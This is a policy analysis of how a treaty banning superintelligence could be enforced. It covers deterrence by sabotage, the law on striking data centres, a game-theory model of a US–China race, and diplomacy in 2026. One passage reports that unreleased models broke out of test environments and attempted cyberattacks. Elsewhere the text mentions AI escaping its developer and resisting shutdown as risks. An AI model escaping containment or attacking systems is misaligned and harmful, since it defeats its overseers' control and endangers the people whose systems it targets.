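A memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026 would have Iran at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that by early December the talks had stalled and the two countries were still exchanging strikes. Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while Trump threatens its nuclear sites, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). That may be partly an excuse, but an attacker can use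 inspectors' reports to choose targets. A superintelligence treaty backed by threats of force would give governments the same reason to keep inspectors out of their data centres.

### Who would use force against an AI project

In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article for *Time*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wanted other governments to be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

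Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes or for violence against AI companies. Yudkowsky replied that he had not proposed a nuclear first strike and that he opposed violence by individuals. He meant that states should enforce an agreement, and should say so clearly enough beforehand that nobody would test whether they would.

The website for his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the same position. Its page *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that leaders who understood superintelligence would not build it, just as they would not start a nuclear war, so most would keep to a treaty. It says force "may be required" against a country that went ahead anyway, and cites the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. The strikes are good evidence that governments will attack a programme they fear, but weaker evidence that force can uphold a treaty,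 because the attackers acted without the Security Council's authority and inspectors lost track of the uranium.

The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would begin with sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt a project only if these failed. Under its article on "protective actions", disruption could mean cyber operations, seizing chips or military attacks on AI hardware. The article forbids using these actions as a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government.

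### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten one another's AI projects even without a treaty, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

If a country racing to build superintelligence loses control of the system, every other country is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to disable its rivals' nuclear forces and dictate terms to them. Either prospect gives rivals reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a country that expects sabotage should hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues think the world is already close to this situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage by methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to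 strikes on data centres.

They want governments to make the arrangement more stable by agreeing in advance how each would respond to a violation, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see what happens inside them. They do not want to close fabs, and would have the United States make more AI chips at home so that a crisis over Taiwan could not cut off its supply.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because the other would destroy it in return. But in nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate after it has been attacked, when it has little left to lose. Under the AI version, a government has to attack first, over a project that might fail by itself or turn out to be harmless.

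### Threats between nuclear powers

Iran had no nuclear weapons, and Israel and the United States could expect to survive its retaliation. The United States and China, the countries most likely to build superintelligence, both have nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, but neither country attacked. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those sites every year since 1992, including years when they were fighting.

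Supporters of deterrence can answer that superintelligence would be a greater danger than another country's bomb. A Chinese leader who believed that an American laboratory was months from permanent control of the world might accept a serious risk of war to stop it, and American leaders might fear that. But the threat would deter only if both governments believed in superintelligence. American leaders who expected only a better chatbot would not believe that China would risk a nuclear war over it.

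Covert sabotage is a more credible threat because it is less likely to start a war. Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2010. Iran did not go to war over it, but it recovered quickly and had more than 16,000 centrifuges at Natanz by the time of the agreement. Repeated sabotage might slow an AI project for longer, but the country with the best AI would probably have the best cyber defences too.

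### When to act

A government that makes a credible threat still has to know when to carry it out. Inspectors had measured Iran's most highly enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, and governments still disagreed about whether Iran meant to build a bomb. AI has no equivalent of 90 per cent enrichment, because nobody knows which model or training run would lead to superintelligence.

Jason Ross Arnold objected to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in the online magazine AI Frontiers in 2025 that a government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Rivals can watch data centres being built, but he argued that DeepSeek's success with modest hardware suggests that what they see can mislead them. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, argued the same year that deterrence would need a clear line well short of superintelligence, so that rivals would have time to respond if somebody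 crossed it.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied in AI Frontiers that deterrence does not require perfect information. A project with thousands of staff and enormous data centres would be hard to hide from foreign intelligence agencies, and nuclear deterrence has worked for decades without precise rules about what would provoke a response. They would treat the automation of AI research as the main warning sign. That is sensible, but companies hand research over to AI one task at a time, so rivals could argue for months about whether enough of it had been automated to justify a response.

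A treaty would define violations more clearly. Under the MIRI draft, an unauthorised training run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be a violation whatever its purpose, and so would expelling inspectors. Governments would still have to act quickly, because a forbidden training run might take only months, whereas the argument over Iran's enrichment lasted more than 20 years.

### Whether attacks delay a programme or hide it

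Past attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it began operating. Iraq then started a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors learned its full extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building, and Syria is not known to have built another.

CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* concludes that the 2025 strikes destroyed important equipment and expertise but did not eliminate the programme, and that whether Iran rebuilds it is a political decision. Iran could rebuild in the tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, which may be deeper than Fordow. The Arms Control Association warns that sending American troops to seize Iran's uranium could strengthen Iranians who want nuclear weapons to deter another attack.

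For AI, the delay would depend heavily on the fabs. Suppose an attack destroyed 1.7 million H100-equivalents, as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Nvidia's output for 2026 equals 23 million H100s, so it could replace them in

1.7 ÷ 23 × 365 ≈ 27 days.

A country under sanctions could not buy from Nvidia. Huawei, which will produce the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s in 2026, would need nearly two years to replace the destroyed chips. If every leading-edge fab had closed, the country would have to rebuild the industry first, so one attack would delay it for much longer.

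An attacker could not be sure of destroying the software, because a trillion-parameter model fits on a portable hard drive, which is much easier to move than canisters of uranium gas. The country attacked would still need chips to run the model or train it further, but it would not have to train a new model from scratch.

Threats also give governments a reason to hide their chips. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres out in the open, but a country expecting an attack would rather put its chips in a mountain or spread them over many small sites. A large AI project would use too much electricity to hide completely, but smaller clusters could be hidden. An attack that ended inspections across a country might stop one forbidden training run but leave other governments unable to find the next.

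### The law on attacking a data centre

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against one another, with two main exceptions. A state may defend itself if an armed attack occurs (Article 51), and the Security Council may authorise force to deal with a threat to peace (Article 42).

Training an AI model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may use force shortly before an armed attack to defend itself. But the traditional test, which the American statesman Daniel Webster set out in the 1840s, requires a need for self-defence that leaves "no moment for deliberation". A training run that might produce something dangerous next year would not meet that test. Some lawyers would allow a state to use force at its last real chance to prevent a catastrophe, which would strengthen the legal case for attacking a superintelligence project. Critics reply that almost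 any government could use such a rule to justify attacking a rival.

States have not accepted that argument for nuclear plants. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack on Osirak. In 2025 the United States told the council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel, a claim many international lawyers rejected. The IAEA points to resolutions in which its member states call any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of international law.

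The Security Council could make an attack lawful by authorising it, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions. The United States or China would veto the use of force against its own project, and could also veto it against a friendly country's.

Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement kept permanent members of the UN Security Council from vetoing the return of sanctions. If a party complained that Iran was seriously breaking its promises, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China say the move was invalid. An AI treaty could copy the procedure for sanctions, but the permanent members would be far less likely to accept automatic permission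 for war.

States could also consent to force in advance. Under the MIRI draft, members would agree not to treat protective actions as aggression and not to retaliate. The African Union's founding treaty already allows it to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, though it has never sent troops on that basis. A 1960 treaty let Britain, Greece and Turkey act to protect the constitution of Cyprus, and Turkey cited it when it invaded in 1974. Most governments did not accept that the treaty allowed an invasion, so states might also dispute which uses of force a general promise in an AI treaty allowed.

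Governments would also lack consent in the cases where they most wanted it. A treaty cannot bind a country that never joined, and a country that had withdrawn could say its consent had ended. The members' promise not to retaliate would be hard to rely on too, since a nuclear power whose data centres had been attacked might decide that the attackers had broken the treaty first.

Advance consent would be more useful for measures short of an attack, such as Plan A's shut-off codes for chips. Withholding a code that both sides had agreed to would be much easier to defend legally than bombing a building, and much less likely to start a war. Withholding codes would not affect older chips without the lock.

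## Which governments would have to agree, and what they have said

No government will accept inspectors or close a chip factory unless it thinks a treaty would serve it better than a race to build superintelligence. The agreement of the United States and China matters most, because they have most of the world's AI chips and nearly all the leading developers. In 2026 they agreed to talk about the dangers of AI, but neither offered to stop developing it.

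### Why both might race when both would rather stop

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It helps explain why two governments might race to build superintelligence even if stopping together would leave both better off.

Suppose each government scores the possible outcomes from 0 to 100. Controlling the only superintelligence scores 100, a world without superintelligence scores 60, and a world in which the rival controls one scores 20. If whoever builds it loses control, everybody dies and the score is 0. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives the average score for each combination of choices, first if both governments put the danger of losing control at 10 per cent, then at 50 per cent. The invented scores illustrate how the choices interact.

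| United States | China | 10% danger: US score, China's score | 50% danger: US score, China's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | Halts | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Races | Halts | 90, 18 | 50, 10 |
| Halts | Races | 18, 90 | 10, 50 |
| Races | Races | 54, 54 | 30, 30 |

At 10 per cent, the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 54. Each would have scored 60 if both had halted.

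When the danger is 50 per cent, a government that trusts its rival to halt would rather halt too, because halting scores 60 and racing scores 50. If it expects the rival to race, it still prefers to race, because racing scores 30 and halting scores 10. The result then depends on what each government expects of the other. With these scores, halting becomes the better choice for a government whose rival halts once the danger passes 40 per cent.

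Governments that fear superintelligence this much need inspectors mainly to reassure them that the other side has stopped. Governments that fear it less also need a penalty for cheating. Suppose that a cheat whom other countries catch and stop scores 40 after sanctions, and that the chance of this happening is *q*. At 10 per cent danger, cheating on a rival that has halted scores

90 × (1 − *q*) + 40 × *q*,

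which falls below 60 once *q* is above 60 per cent. A treaty could therefore work between governments that think catastrophe unlikely, if inspectors were good enough and other countries acted on what they found.

The country in the lead is harder to persuade. If the United States expected an 80 per cent chance of winning and estimated the danger at 10 per cent, it would value a race at about 76 and turn down a treaty worth 60. It would prefer the treaty only if it estimated the danger at more than about 29 per cent. China, with a 20 per cent chance of winning, would value the race at about 32 and have good reason to sign.

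The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which includes Scher and colleagues, describes how a halt could break down. A state may race to build superintelligence if it thinks it can finish before anyone stops it. Other states would probably try to sabotage the project, but any that have their own chips and doubt sabotage will work may abandon the treaty and race too.

### The countries whose agreement matters

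The MIRI team thinks that if only the leading country halted, the country in second place would catch up and carry on. The team doesn't estimate how long catching up would take, but it might not be long, since the best downloadable models, some of them Chinese, are only six to seven months behind the best private ones in cyberattack skills.

China could also continue well past today's level. It has received about 10 per cent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, which would be 4.2 million H100-equivalents by September 2026. Half of those, running at 40 per cent of full speed, could perform 10²⁸ FLOP in under five months. An American halt would slow Chinese developers, who would have no newer American models to learn from, but it would not stop them.

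A joint halt by the United States and China would probably provide more time, though the MIRI team gives no figure for that either. Other countries have received the remaining 18 per cent of chips, or about 7.6 million H100-equivalents, and a country with one million of them could perform 10²⁸ FLOP in about ten months. But these chips are spread across many countries, and few developers outside the United States and China are close to the frontier. The best known, Google DeepMind, is based in London but belongs to an American company.

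The MIRI team also counts Taiwan and the Netherlands as key countries, because of TSMC and ASML. South Korea matters for its memory makers, and Germany and Japan for equipment. One of these countries can do a lot by itself to keep outsiders from making the best AI chips, as the Dutch did by refusing to let ASML ship EUV machines to China. But inspecting or closing all the leading-edge fabs would require the agreement of every country that has one. Governments would find it much easier to accept inspectors than to give up the plants, so a single refusal is more likely to defeat a plan to dismantle the fabs than a plan to inspect them.

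### Countries that stay outside

The MIRI team would like a treaty to have at least as many members as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but thinks it could work with fewer. A coalition that controlled AI chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could keep other countries from training dangerous models, or at least slow those countries down and make secret projects easier to find.

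Members could use the coalition's data centres for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Members would deny outsiders chips and chipmaking machines and refuse to import their AI services. The draft treaty's ban on some research would apply to members' citizens abroad, so researchers who moved to continue banned work would risk arrest. Researchers who stayed could get paid positions in safer research.

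These measures are partly meant to protect the coalition from pressure by its own companies. Firms outside the coalition could sell AI more cheaply because they wouldn't have to pay for safety checks or monitoring, and their competitors inside might then press their governments to leave. The outside firms would also lobby their own governments against joining, since they could keep the profits from a more powerful AI while the rest of the world shared the danger.

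The argument is strongest for the first few years, when a country with few chips could do little. The MIRI team expects chips outside the coalition to wear out, but most existing chips are so new that this will take until well into the 2030s. The team accepts that better algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage, though it thinks this would take a country with few chips many years.

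That depends on how much the country can learn from others. If superintelligence took 10²⁸ FLOP with today's algorithms, a country with 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to wait about four years at the threefold rate of progress before it could train one within a year. At a ninefold rate, the wait would be only two years. A small isolated team could hardly keep up the ninefold rate, but it might not have to if researchers elsewhere kept publishing or somebody leaked their methods.

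### What lawmakers and governments did in 2026

The table lists the main steps toward a ban, or toward some other limit on AI, in the order they became public.

| Date | Step | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| June | Miotti reports that over 150 British and Canadian lawmakers want binding limits | Nothing |
| 15 September | The press reports that more than 70 British MPs and peers support a bill to ban superintelligence | Nothing, and the government opposes the bill |
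| 21 September | 22 countries declare at the United Nations that AI must stay under human control | No binding measures |
| 23 September | Two members of the US Congress unveil a bill to ban superintelligence | Nothing unless it becomes law |
| 25–26 September | The United States and China announce an AI dialogue | Further talks and a channel for communicating about incidents |
| 29 September | AI companies sign a safety agreement with the White House | Voluntary measures |
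| Mid-November | A Chinese Communist Party journal warns that AI could threaten human survival | Nothing |
| 20 November | Trump says he and Xi Jinping agreed on "joint guardrails" | No published details |

The American bill is the most ambitious of these. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by two progressives, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need approval to deploy an advanced system. Individuals who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty".

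Their definition of superintelligence is broader than the usual one because it includes AI that merely matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might decide that some existing models qualify. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, even though supporters of a ban think people could not control one once it existed.

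Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill doesn't mention chip factories. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The bill has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress, and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

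In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel proposed a ban, and more than 70 members of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government thinks a ban is not the right approach. British bills rarely become law without the government's support. In October another MP, Ben Lake, planned to use a Commons debate to call for limits on superintelligent AI and an international agreement (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

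Ministers explained their policy more fully when a member of the House of Lords asked about international rules for superintelligence. They said Britain shares information about advanced models with other countries and chairs an international network on AI testing (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). At home, existing regulators supervise most AI at the point of use. Supervision at that point could deal with a faulty medical chatbot, but a superintelligence might escape from the company training it before anyone used it.

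Miotti mentions the Canadian campaign only alongside the British one, and says that its members' demands range from binding limits to a ban. The article describes the chip factories as part of a narrow supply chain that would help governments monitor a ban, and doesn't propose closing them. It appeared in *Persuasion*, which also publishes Francis Fukuyama, and some people have mistakenly credited it to him.

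### The United Nations and the AI companies

AI was a major subject when the UN General Assembly opened in September. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". Finland and Norway led the 22-country declaration, and Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The declaration could not become a worldwide ban without the United States.

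The next day, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke to the Security Council. They asked governments to cooperate, agree on standards for testing models, and make companies disclose incidents more fully. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had also called for slower development that month. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) reports that they did so after several unreleased models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

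Such a slowdown would still let companies build superintelligence eventually. Shared tests would reveal more about each model, but a company that passed them could then train a stronger one. Miotti points out that Altman has called superhuman AI the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, yet describes OpenAI as above all a "superintelligence research company". Altman's position is consistent if researchers can learn to control stronger models as they build them, or if someone less careful would otherwise build superintelligence first.

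Aguirre wanted governments to go further than the companies asked, but did not propose a complete ban. Companies would need a licence before developing or releasing a system, and executives would face criminal liability for serious harm. Governments would stop work on the most dangerous abilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Any country, even one with no AI industry, could also shut unsafe companies out of its market without waiting for a treaty.

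The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia signed its Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment on 29 September, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), from the website ChinaTechNews. But the US government could probably enforce a halt on American companies if it wanted to. It had already used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and the newly released Fable 5, and Anthropic had to disable both, Miotti reports.

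### The talks between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. After the Washington visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had begun calling all AI "super intelligence", so the name doesn't necessarily mean the talks are about superintelligence. In its version of the announcement, China calls them an AI dialogue.

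*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also from ChinaTechNews, quotes both versions. The two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November. Neither government's wording on the dialogue mentions limits on training, chips or fabs. The channel could still be useful, because a government that detected a dangerous AI could warn the other, which might otherwise mistake the AI's actions for a deliberate attack. The second stage of Scher and colleagues' scenario also includes secure lines between senior officials.

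The Shenzhen meeting took place on 19 November. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language record, Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against AI risks together and keep AI under human control, and Trump proposed cooperating on "super intelligence", farm products and energy. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese record doesn't mention the AI dialogue, a ban or chip factories.

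Trump said the next day that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave one detail, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government could keep that promise and still build a superintelligence in a civilian laboratory.

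Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump again opposed worldwide rules on the day of the meeting. These positions are compatible if he objects to handing power to an international body but not to a deal with Xi. If so, he might accept a treaty that Washington and Beijing control jointly, like the MIRI draft, more readily than one under the United Nations.

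### The warning in *Qiushi*

A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published an article about AI under the name Qing Yuan. An extract on the journal's website warns that AI in an intelligence explosion could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. It adds that no country can manage such risks alone.

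According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls the journal article's language about existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative Chinese publication. But the article doesn't call for slower development, and it may express only the journal's opinion. Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same dangers, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Some Chinese companies, however, want to speed up AI self-improvement. Zhipu, for example, hopes to make its next model "fully self-training".

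The extract also includes a complaint that a few rich countries have 87 per cent of large AI models while most developing countries lack the computing infrastructure to build their own. It doesn't mention chip factories, and a shortage of computing power is an argument for making more chips. If Chinese negotiators take the same view, they may ask for a larger share of the world's AI computing before they discuss closing the factories that make the chips.

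### The case against a ban

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the idea that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity. He has long argued that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence, because they don't understand the physical world well enough. He also argues that an intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone, that engineers can make AI safer step by step, as they did with aircraft, and that limits on research would leave AI in the hands of a few companies.

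Language models' progress in 2026, including their growing role in AI research, has weakened the first of these arguments. The second does not address the whole worry, since an AI with almost any ambitious goal could have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The comparison with aircraft works only if early failures are small enough to learn from. But if LeCun is right, the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ FLOP cap would stop many useful models to prevent a danger they do not pose.

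The Center for Data Innovation is a Washington think tank that opposes heavy regulation of technology. Its director, Daniel Castro, argued in 2023 that governments should regulate AI by its results in particular industries rather than restrict the technology as a whole. For superintelligence, this would mean enforcing laws against fraud, hacking or unsafe medical products while research continued. People would keep the benefits, and regulators could respond to harms they had seen instead of guessing at future ones. Governments handle most technologies this way, but supporters of a ban doubt that anyone could respond after a superintelligence's first serious failure.

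Many American officials fear losing to China. In a May 2025 interview, Vice President JD Vance asked what would happen if the United States paused and China did not. In September 2026, Trump answered warnings about AI by saying that the United States was leading China, according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). Fear of losing to China is a strong objection to the United States halting alone, but a much weaker one to a treaty that takes effect only after China has also agreed and let inspectors in. Officials might still reasonably doubt that inspectors could find everything.

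Miotti answers that no country, including China, would benefit from building something that could overpower its own security forces. He accepts that few people in Washington want to cooperate with other countries, but says people were equally pessimistic about limiting nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. The nuclear record is less encouraging for a ban than he suggests, because India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. The world has survived several new nuclear powers, but a ban on superintelligence would fail if one country built it.

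### Threats and Chinese consent

China has its own reasons to be suspicious of a slowdown. If one began while American companies were ahead, it could look like a way to keep them there. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Stanisland Magazine.

Salib and Goldstein share this expectation and argue that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten China with "throttling" and to give that up in exchange for a deal that slows AI in both countries. In the game above, such a threat would lower China's score for racing. If the danger were 10 per cent and the United States had halted, China would score 90 by racing and 60 by halting, so the threat would have to lower the racing score by more than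 30 points for halting to score higher.

Their plan is to slow AI down, but a government could use the same threat to seek a ban. A ban might even offer China better terms, because neither country would win the race, whereas a slowdown could preserve the American lead until superintelligence is built.

The United States could carry out such a threat by tightening its export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, though American and allied companies would lose sales. China could retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare-earth metals, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. Retaliation could wreck the negotiations, but if each country could punish the other for racing, the United States would also have a stronger reason to keep its side of a deal.
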